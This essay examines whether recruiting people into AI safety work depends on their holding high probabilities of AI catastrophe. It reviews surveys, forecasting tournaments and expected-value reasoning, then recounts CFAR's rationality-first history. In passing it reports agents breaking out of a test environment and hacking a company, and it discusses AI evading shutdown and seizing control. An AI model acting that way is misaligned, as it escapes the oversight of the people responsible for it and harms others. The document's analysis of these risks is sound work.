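# Whether recruiting for AI safety requires convincing people of high catastrophe probabilities

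## What recruits are asked to believe, and how far estimates of the risk differ

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some practitioners work on familiar failures, such as biased decisions or unreliable software. Others prepare for the possibility that highly capable AI systems escape human control, or that people use them to do damage from which humanity never recovers. They study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, how to detect when the systems do not, and what governments should require of the companies that build them. University groups, fellowships and non-profit organisations recruit people into this work, and their organisers have to decide early on how likely a newcomer must think a catastrophe is for joining to make sense.

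How much risk recruits need to believe in depends on what they are asked to commit. A student who takes on a three-month research project gives up little and may simply find the problem interesting. An adviser to a ministry can treat an AI catastrophe like a pandemic, which deserves a plan even though it probably won't strike next year. A 40-year-old doctor who retrains to work on AI safety gives up a lot and will want some idea of how large the danger is.

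People in the field often express the risk as a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Time spans and conditions differ from one speaker to the next, so a p(doom) is incomplete without them. A p(doom) below 1% is low, 1% to 10% is moderate, 10% to 50% is high, and above 50% is very high.

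Whether a moderate or even a low estimate is enough depends on expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A small chance of losing everything can outweigh a near-certain but limited loss. For one recruit, the calculation depends on marginal contribution, the difference that one additional person makes, which may be larger or smaller than the average contribution of people already in the field. Each recruit therefore has a break-even probability, the p(doom) at which AI safety work does as much expected good as their best alternative. Two equally rational people can have very different break-even points because one has a better alternative or less talent for the work.

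Recruiters reach people by two routes. Direct recruitment presents the arguments about AI risk, or the research problems, from the start. Rationality-first recruitment teaches general reasoning skills in the expectation that some of those who learn them will then choose AI safety work. Its success may therefore also depend on what p(doom) well-trained reasoners arrive at. If they settle on a few percent, the programme works as recruitment only if such moderate estimates are enough to lead people into the field.

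### Surveys of researchers

The best-known estimate, 5%, comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One version of their question concerned the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the same answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A newcomer who hears only "AI researchers say 5%" will wrongly assume that the researchers roughly agreed.

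There is also a dispute about whether the respondents represent the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited. He declined after reading the questions, and told *Scientific American* for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would arrive. Roughly one in seven of those invited took part. If people who dislike the premise decline, as Dietterich did, the median among the rest will be too high. This objection applies less to the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which doesn't assume any particular machine and which many respondents answered with a number at or near zero. Still, 5% can't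 be taken as the view of the whole profession, and the field has changed enormously in the three years since the survey.

Several later surveys measured attitudes or risk tolerance and did not produce new estimates of p(doom). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and argue that surveys built around predictions mask how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In November 2026 Sandle, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy preference that a researcher could hold with a p(doom) of either 2% or 60%.

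Surveys about acceptable risk show the same gap. A study of 272 experts, summarised by MIT Sloan, put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds of tolerability. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners. According to its *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. A practitioner with a threshold of 1% and one with a threshold of 20% can both count towards that figure. The result does show that people can decide a risk is too large without agreeing on its size, and many recruits will be in that position.

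*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports estimates far above the 2023 median from people who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. Before the discussion began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the same question. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper's first explanation is self-selection, since people who give up an evening to hear about extinction tend already to think it likely. This is a selection effect, meaning that a group's views reflect who joined it rather than what its members learned. The organisers had also added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and asked more than two years later, so self-selection can't explain the whole tenfold difference in medians. For recruiters, the views of people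 who attend such an event are a poor guide to what other people believe.

### Forecasters and specialists

Forecasting tournaments pay participants to spend longer on their answers than survey respondents do, and they include superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record in such contests. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and explained their forecasts in writing. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked until then, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards those who best predict what the other participants will say. Hadshar reported the AI results in a post written with the institute.

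The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts from the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed in May and June 2026. Experts gave separate probabilities for two scenarios, one in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and one in which progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the medians from this exercise and the earlier one.

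| AI-caused outcome and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
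| More than 10% of people die within five years, experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, AI experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The definition of the disaster matters nearly as much, since the same superforecasters gave a low probability of extinction but a moderate one that a tenth of humanity would die. The assumed pace of progress also matters, as experts in 2026 thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. The 2022 and 2026 rows can't be read as a trend, because the panels had different members and the 2022 forecasters were not given a scenario.

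Some of the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk evidently came from doubt that powerful AI would arrive at all. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, organisers told participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour. The superforecasters who replied had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% in the main tournament. Under the new assumption, they raised that to 1%, and gave 3% by 2200. Their forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a forecaster who now takes the assumption for granted would presumably give a higher estimate from the start.

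Superforecasters who doubt that AI will end humanity can still expect it to cause serious accidents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability in 2026 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among the experts.

In the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to divide the time of 100 new researchers, and separately an extra $10,000, among existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters' median p(doom) was well under 1%, yet they would have sent more newcomers into AI safety than into work on nuclear weapons or pandemics. They were choosing only among catastrophic risks, though, and a recruit must also compare AI safety with everything else a career might achieve.

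In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether longer discussion would narrow the disagreement. It brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views: eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. In this adversarial collaboration, the two sides worked together to look for evidence that would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.10%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments they had heard.

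The sceptics and the concerned participants understood one another well enough to summarise each other's case. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with sceptics giving a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is hard, while concerned participants pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years and for a broader set of outcomes that includes large falls in population or very low well-being, at 40% for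 the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community referred the concerned experts. The estimates of 0.12% and 20% therefore show how far apart two informed groups can stay, but they are weak evidence of what the typical forecaster or specialist thinks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics would go from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked the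 AI firm Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This is the kind of evidence the sceptics said they were waiting for, though not the specific finding they named, so their 2023 figure may be out of date.

### What a newcomer hears in 2026

Many newcomers will ask a chatbot about the risk before they ask a person. In November 2026, Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, so the models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' had. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and extra reasoning barely changed them. 88% of answers gave loss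 of control over AI as the most likely cause.

Kauk thinks the models are mostly repeating published human estimates, because 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the estimates were probably in their training data. A student who asks almost any model will therefore get an answer near 10% and may conclude that the experts agree.

A student who reads the news instead will find the views of named researchers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at "at least" 10% in a video that The Jerusalem Post described in September 2026, and called that figure "ridiculously high". Nanda gave no time span, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from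 human feedback, gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That phrase can't be assigned to a probability band, because one reader might take it to mean 5% and another 40%.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who regards predictions of imminent extinction as irresponsible, reports two further estimates second-hand in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He lists about 50%, with no time span, for Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI non-profit Resolution and formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. He lists 70% within three years for Marcus Williams, an estimate that assumes no regulation or slowdown.

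The estimates from Williams and Irving don't establish which of them is more worried, though Williams sounds more so. Williams's 70% assumes no slowdown, so the overall probability also depends on how likely Williams thinks a slowdown is and how dangerous the world would remain if one came. For illustration, even odds of a slowdown and a 10% risk if it happens would give an overall probability of 40% (half of 70% plus half of 10%), which is below Irving's 50%. Irving's figure, however, has no stated time frame. If it covers the next century, the share that falls in the next three years might be a few percent, but if it covers the next decade, that share could be much larger.

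Even one person's estimates can fall in two bands, depending on the outcome being estimated. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* records the views of an anonymous computer science professor who also works on the alignment team of a major AI company. This researcher put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and permanent human disempowerment by the same date at 85%. A recruiter could quote either figure as the professor's p(doom). The 2022 tournament counted only extinction and mass death, so it did not cover most of what worries this researcher.

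Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. People have little practice in telling one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand. A superforecaster's 0.38% is therefore safer to read as "well under 1%", since even a small error in it becomes large when multiplied by billions of lives.

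The rationality-first recruiter's premise that skilled reasoners settle on a few percent has mixed support. It fits the tournament's AI experts, who put extinction at 3%, and the 5% median from 2023, though the answers behind that median varied widely. People with proven forecasting records have given far lower estimates. Within the tournament, the superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers were lower still, at 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the five AI experts who did best on that measure gave 0.24%. Hadshar warns against relying too heavily on these results, because this measure, called reciprocal scoring, is new and superforecasters are a small social group who know how their colleagues think. Superforecasters' records also rest mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

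Many specialists have given much higher estimates, and they are not obviously worse at forecasting their own subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a group whose median forecasts for that year were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A programme that teaches people to reason well should therefore expect some of its best students to estimate the risk at 0.1% and others at 30%, each able to defend their estimate.

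## Working out how small a probability still justifies the work

A student who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 30% might both have good reason to join the field, or both have good reason to stay out, depending on how much of the risk one person can remove and what else that person could do with a career.

### A 1% chance, without longtermism

*Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (Nanda, 2022) argues that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime is enough to justify working to prevent it. The essay advises people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them began with longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, because so many people could live in it. Nanda thought this weakened the case, since longtermism is controversial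 and each extra claim gives listeners another chance to disagree. People can see why a 1% chance of AI killing everyone now alive matters without accepting a theory about future generations.

The 1% was a minimum, and Nanda's own estimate at the time was 10% to 20%. The argument for the minimum is that evolution produced the human brain through a crude search, under tight limits on energy and the size of a baby's head, so engineers can probably do better. Developers also find it hard to specify exactly what an AI system should pursue. If a system outperforms people at important tasks, can carry out plans and understands what power would let it do, it may pursue the wrong goal and have reason to compete with humans for control. Nanda thought this argument was plausible enough to support 1%, though not certain to hold. People don't need to be inclined to calculate expected value to act on a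 1% risk, since almost everyone already wants bridges and aeroplanes to be far safer than one failure in a thousand.

The words "within my lifetime" matter because a catastrophe in 2095 would kill few of the people alive in 2026, most of whom will have died of something else by then. A recruiter whose argument doesn't rely on longtermism should therefore ask about the next few decades, rather than count the whole p(doom) for 2100 as a risk to people alive now.

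Economists can reach a similar conclusion with the methods that governments use to value safety. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per capita. In the paper's main scenario, which has a 1% risk and gives no weight to future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% at a risk of 0.5%, and to zero at 0.1%, where even the first dollar would buy too little safety. Jones estimates that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about a third of 1%. These spending figures assume that money can eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. When Jones varied the assumptions across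 10 million simulations, the best level of spending was zero in a third of them.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI, together costing less than $400 billion over a decade, would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The American lives saved would alone be worth $646 billion, so the measures pass a standard cost-benefit test. The 0.1 points is their judgement rather than a measurement. It implies a cost of up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide, which is low by the standards of a transport ministry. It would appeal less to a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, because the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, according to *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. AI accounts for only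 a small part of the $400 billion, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI safety is good value, but it does show how much the answer depends on what else the money could fund.

### The sum for one recruit

A 1% risk of extinction is a very large problem, but a recruit also needs to know how much of it one person can solve. The calculation has three parts:

expected lives saved = p(doom) × share of the risk one person removes × lives at stake

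Because the formula counts deaths, its p(doom) should cover only extinction, not futures in which people survive but lose control to AI.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together remove 10% of the risk, however large it is. On average, each person removes 0.001% of it. If extinction were otherwise certain, each would save 82,000 of the 8.2 billion lives at stake. Multiplying that figure by p(doom) gives the expected number of lives saved per person. At 3%, the AI experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it is about 2,460. At 50%, it is 41,000. At 0.12%, the sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, it is about 98.

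Suppose the recruit's best alternative would save 40 lives, about as many as a person would save by giving $5,000 a year to an effective malaria charity over a 40-year career. The break-even probability is then 40 divided by 82,000, or about 0.05%. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is more than twice that.

This estimate probably overstates a recruit's impact, though, because it credits a newcomer with the average contribution. The first people in a field tend to take the most promising work. According to a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, which estimates the value of such a career under different beliefs, 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. If a newcomer adds a tenth of the average contribution, the break-even probability rises to about 0.5%.

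| p(doom), extinction only | Expected lives saved at the average contribution | Expected lives saved at a tenth of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 98 | 10 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 312 | 31 |
| 1% | 820 | 82 |
| 3% | 2,460 | 246 |
| 50% | 41,000 | 4,100 |

If p(doom) is 0.38%, a superforecaster's estimate, someone who contributes a tenth as much as the average AI safety worker would be expected to save fewer lives than an alternative that saves 40. If p(doom) is 1%, they would be expected to save twice as many as the alternative.

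A tenth of the average is a reasonable guess for the newest person's contribution if every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk, so that going from 5,000 people to 10,000 helps only as much as going from 50 to 100. The newest person's contribution is then the average divided by the natural logarithm of the workforce, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 people. But the same commenter also suggested that each doubling might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. Then the next recruit after 10,000 would remove between 0.0007% and 0.0015% of it, about as much as the average person in the example, because the whole field would be reducing the risk by far more than 10%.

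People also differ in how much they can contribute. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* models a field in which a tenth of the workers produce 90% of the benefit, so the median worker achieves about a ninth of the mean. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* recommends that newcomers who don't know how good they will be use the mean, since they may turn out to be among the few who matter most, and reconsider once they find out. That is sensible advice for a student trying a summer project. A 40-year-old with good evidence of being a typical contributor should apply both discounts, which puts the break-even probability between 4% and 5%. The median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% would barely justify the work for this person.

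A better alternative raises the break-even probability, as a smaller contribution does. A software engineer who gives $100,000 a year to the malaria charity for 40 years saves about 800 lives. To do more good in AI safety, the engineer would need a p(doom) of about 1% at the average contribution and about 10% at a tenth of it. Counting future people lowers the break-even probability. Counting one future person for each person now alive halves it, and a longtermist who counts trillions of future people will get a figure so close to zero that it justifies almost any work that reduces the risk at all.

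Recruiters who reuse someone else's calculation should check whether it expresses the reduction in risk as a share of the total or in percentage points. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, equivalent to about 8,000 present lives. In the post's simplest model, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000 and reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, so each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. The post assumes that the risk is above 20%. A 3% risk can't fall by 10 points, and in the worked example a recruit with a p(doom) of 3% averts only 0.3 microdooms.

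The mathematician Timothy Gowers advises a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.1% of 8.2 billion). This is the combined effect of all the mathematicians who take part, so it is a good reason to set up an institute but doesn't settle whether any one mathematician should join. If 1,000 joined, the average would be 8,200 lives each, and the next to join would probably add less. Whether 0.1 points is realistic also depends on p(doom). Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% has to believe that mathematicians can remove a hundredth of the risk, but at 0.12% the share rises to five-sixths.

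### When the chance of making a difference is tiny

In the worked example, a recruit with a p(doom) of 3% saves 2,460 lives in expectation, but has about one chance in 3.3 million of averting the catastrophe and will otherwise save nobody. Many people are unwilling to give up a career for odds like that, and they call the argument a Pascal's mugging, which means being moved by a tiny chance of a vast benefit.

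In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) explains why a high p(doom) doesn't rule out that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, though people often claim that it does. In Thornley's story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the passer-by should still keep the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the toss. The decision should depend on the probability that handing over the wallet changes the outcome. By the same reasoning, a recruit with a p(doom) of 50% and nothing useful to offer has less reason to join than one with a p(doom) of 1% and a skill that the field lacks.

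Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is large enough, partly because anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four steps of acquaintance. This reason isn't very persuasive, since we are just as close to the people who decide on taxes and wars, and most of us have no noticeable influence on either.

A better answer, from *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, is that people regularly act on such odds without anyone thinking them foolish. Pilots train for jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours. People vote in elections with 10 million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is at best about one in a million. Astronomers watch for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity, though the chance that one hits Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million.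 The post proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging.

A recruit with a p(doom) of 50% easily clears that threshold, with a 1 in 200,000 chance of averting catastrophe, but the recruit at 3% does not. Thornley's post allows for this by counting risks that people reduce together. Looking both ways before crossing a road once prevents almost nothing, but many more people would die in a country where nobody looked. In the worked example, 10,000 people with a p(doom) of 3% together have about a 1 in 333 chance of averting catastrophe. According to one reply to the post, altruists who each refuse to help because their own part is too small will together leave in place a risk they all wanted to reduce.

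Small contributions add up only if the group achieves something. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* objects that most calculations assume that some measure would cut the risk by at least 1% and that people are competent to carry it out. Success would take simultaneous political, philosophical and technical advances on problems that nobody has yet specified well. By comparison, researchers have spent a decade just trying to establish how much good it does to treat people for intestinal worms. If only present people count, the post concludes, malaria nets look like the better buy. In the worked example, if the 10,000 people remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises from 0.05% to about 5%, even before any discount for arriving late. This is a stronger objection to Nanda's argument than the Pascal's mugging worry, and a recruiter can answer it only by pointing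 to particular projects that seem likely to work.

### Very low estimates and uncertainty

Some people distrust the calculation when p(doom) is very low, because very small probabilities are hard to judge. One reply to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* distinguishes probabilities that rest on evidence, such as those for asteroid impacts, from probabilities that people have more or less made up. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and of how much of that risk one person removes, are closer to the second kind.

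A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, that people shouldn't take rough expected-value estimates literally. When a calculation based on little evidence shows an enormous benefit, the most likely explanation is an error, so a careful reader will reduce the figure a lot. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* accepts this but wants people to make the reduction explicitly. Someone who finds AI risk outlandish can divide their estimate by ten or a hundred, but should then act on the result instead of dismissing the subject.

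Uncertainty also raises estimates more easily than it lowers them. Suppose a person thinks 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right. The formula should use their average, about 0.05%, so the possibility that 0.1% is a hundred times too high only halves the estimate. If the person instead thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 5%, fifty times higher than 0.1%.

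In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) bases his case on uncertainty. Nobody can be sure that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more than a decade away, so he thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. Nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it for long either. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take.

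The 1% here is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not p(doom). If its arrival had a 10% chance of ending in extinction, p(doom) over those five years would be 0.1%. At that probability, safety work still beats the 40-life alternative for someone who makes the average contribution, but not for someone who makes a tenth of it. Chappell's argument therefore gives newcomers good reason to look into the problem and societies good reason to fund research, but it doesn't show that any particular person should change careers.

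The argument is strongest against people who are very confident that there is no danger. The sceptics who ended the 2023 collaboration at 0.12% had spent weeks hearing from experts who ended at 20%. An estimate of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that those experts are right, since 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. Someone who gives the experts even a 5% chance of being right should have a p(doom) of at least 1%. The sceptics can fairly answer that, by this method, any group could raise everyone else's estimates just by naming a large enough number. They can also say that they gave the concerned experts little weight because they had heard their arguments and found them weak.

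A writer who puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76% gives several reasons for people with similar views to support safety work. Forecasting AI draws on so many disciplines that no one should be confident in a low estimate. Too much caution would sacrifice some innovation and growth, but too little could doom humanity. The public already distrusts AI, so governments will probably regulate it whatever specialists think, and people who like the technology should want competent people to write the rules. This last reason would hold even if p(doom) were zero, and policy recruits who are uncomfortable with talk of extinction may find it the most persuasive.

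The same writer values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion and concludes that even a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify spending $1 trillion. Recruiters should avoid this mistake, because the conclusion is true only if the money removes the entire risk. If it removes a tenth of the risk, no one should pay more than $100 billion.

### Work that adds to the risk

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that a recruit's work reduces the risk, but comments on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* list several ways it might increase it. Safety research can reassure decision-makers who should be worried. A researcher who wants recognition may publish an idea that helps someone build something dangerous. Fixes for minor failures may prevent the small accidents that would have led people to take stronger precautions. One commenter quotes Alexander Berger discussing researcher Michael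 Nielsen's view that early concern about AI risk helped lead to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI development. Berger didn't say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the effective altruism community had given the possibility too little attention.

*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* responds that with so much at stake, the harm would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of lowering the risk of extinction. This is a poor response, because work that raises the risk of extinction puts the same 8.2 billion lives at stake. If a project has a 60% chance of removing some risk and a 40% chance of adding an equal amount, its net effect is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain, so the break-even probability is five times as high. If those chances are reversed, the project does harm on balance at any p(doom), and the harm grows as p(doom) rises. Convincing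 recruits that catastrophe is more likely can't make a bad project worth joining, so recruiters need a view about which projects help.

### Where the level still matters

If a moderate p(doom) is enough for many people to join, the exact figure may not matter much, as *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues. It says AI is probably the only source of existential risk above 1%, so anyone whose p(doom) is higher than that should already prioritize AI over other existential risks. It adds that the field needs to quickly try as many promising projects as it can, whether the true figure is 1% or 99%.

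This is reasonable advice for a student deciding whether to spend a summer on the subject, though the student should still ask what difference they can make. It is much less useful to people who already work on AI and have to decide how to act. One commenter who works on setting priorities replied that trustworthy estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk. They would affect how much to spend, how long a company should delay a release for safety testing, and whether a country should race to build advanced AI first. A government has reason to hurry if it mainly fears what a rival would do with the technology, but reason to slow down if it mainly fears losing control of its own systems. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP a year to 23.2%.

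A recruit's estimate of the probability also affects which work they should choose. Some people try to prevent AI systems from taking control away from humans. Others prepare for problems that will matter mainly if humans stay in control, such as how to share the wealth that AI creates or how to stop a small group from using it to seize power. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%, and both kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected. Preventing a takeover is then 60 times as valuable by the first person's estimate as by the second's. The first person sees a 40% chance that preparing for a future under human control will be useful, and the second sees a 99% chance, so the first should value that work about 0.4 times as much as the second does.

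Combining the two, the person at 60% should favour takeover prevention over the other work about 150 times as strongly as the person at 1% does. Each might still do a little of both, since the first few people to work on a neglected problem often achieve the most, but the person at 60% should put nearly all their effort into preventing a takeover and the person at 1% should put most of theirs elsewhere. A near-certain catastrophe can also make helping less valuable, because if almost nothing could prevent it, one more person's work will remove hardly any of the risk.

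## Deciding whether to teach reasoning first

Recruiters who think the case for AI safety is sound have a reason to teach careful thinking before they mention AI. People who can weigh evidence and probabilities will work through the case themselves, and those who join will know why they did. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran workshops from 2012 to 2020, partly for this reason. Not all of its staff shared this aim, and for several years its main workshops had no official AI content.

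### How CFAR went about it

CFAR came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Anna Salamon, who was often in charge of CFAR, joined the field in 2008, when she estimates that about twenty people were doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs. In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, she describes working very hard in those years and feeling cut off from almost everyone else because they didn't grasp the danger. The first camps, in 2012, were still legally part of MIRI and included a class or two on AI safety.

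CFAR then dropped AI from its official programme, though Salamon has since said that AI remained a large part of her own motivation and affected whom she admitted. She also wanted guests to learn Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, partly because she thought it would help them follow the argument about AI. Some colleagues had joined to build a cause-neutral organisation, one that helps people pursue whatever goals they already have. Salamon later acknowledged that she had handled this badly with two of them, which she blamed mostly on poor planning.

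CFAR's main workshop could lead people into AI safety without staff having to tell them how likely a catastrophe was. Staff chose about 25 people for a retreat of four and a half days. The participants learned techniques such as double crux, in which two people who disagree look for the belief that would change both their minds, and practised them on their own problems, including what to do with their careers. Afterwards they joined an alumni network in which many members cared about AI risk. From 2015, some could go on to specialised programmes, such as a three-week summer fellowship that CFAR ran for MIRI. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes the fellowship as "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". A few participants moved to the Bay Area to work there or to help found other organisations.

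In December 2016 CFAR announced that AI safety was now its explicit aim, and Salamon (2016) gave the reasons in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She thought the poor quality of the field's collective thinking held it back more than a shortage of people who endorse AI safety did. Making AI safe is a research problem, and, as she wrote, "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." A recruit who has merely adopted the field's current views therefore adds little. Salamon called the usual kind of outreach "signal boosting" and CFAR's alternative "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how far a person's probabilities fall from what happens. CFAR would focus on AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works.

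In a comment on Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), Salamon described CFAR's aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and added that she hadn't yet found a clear way to say it. The two aims are compatible if the training helps only when nobody steers it towards a conclusion. In line with this, she promised that staff would give students all the information they would want, including facts that might lead them to what the staff considered the wrong answer, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. She also promised that CFAR would avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked.

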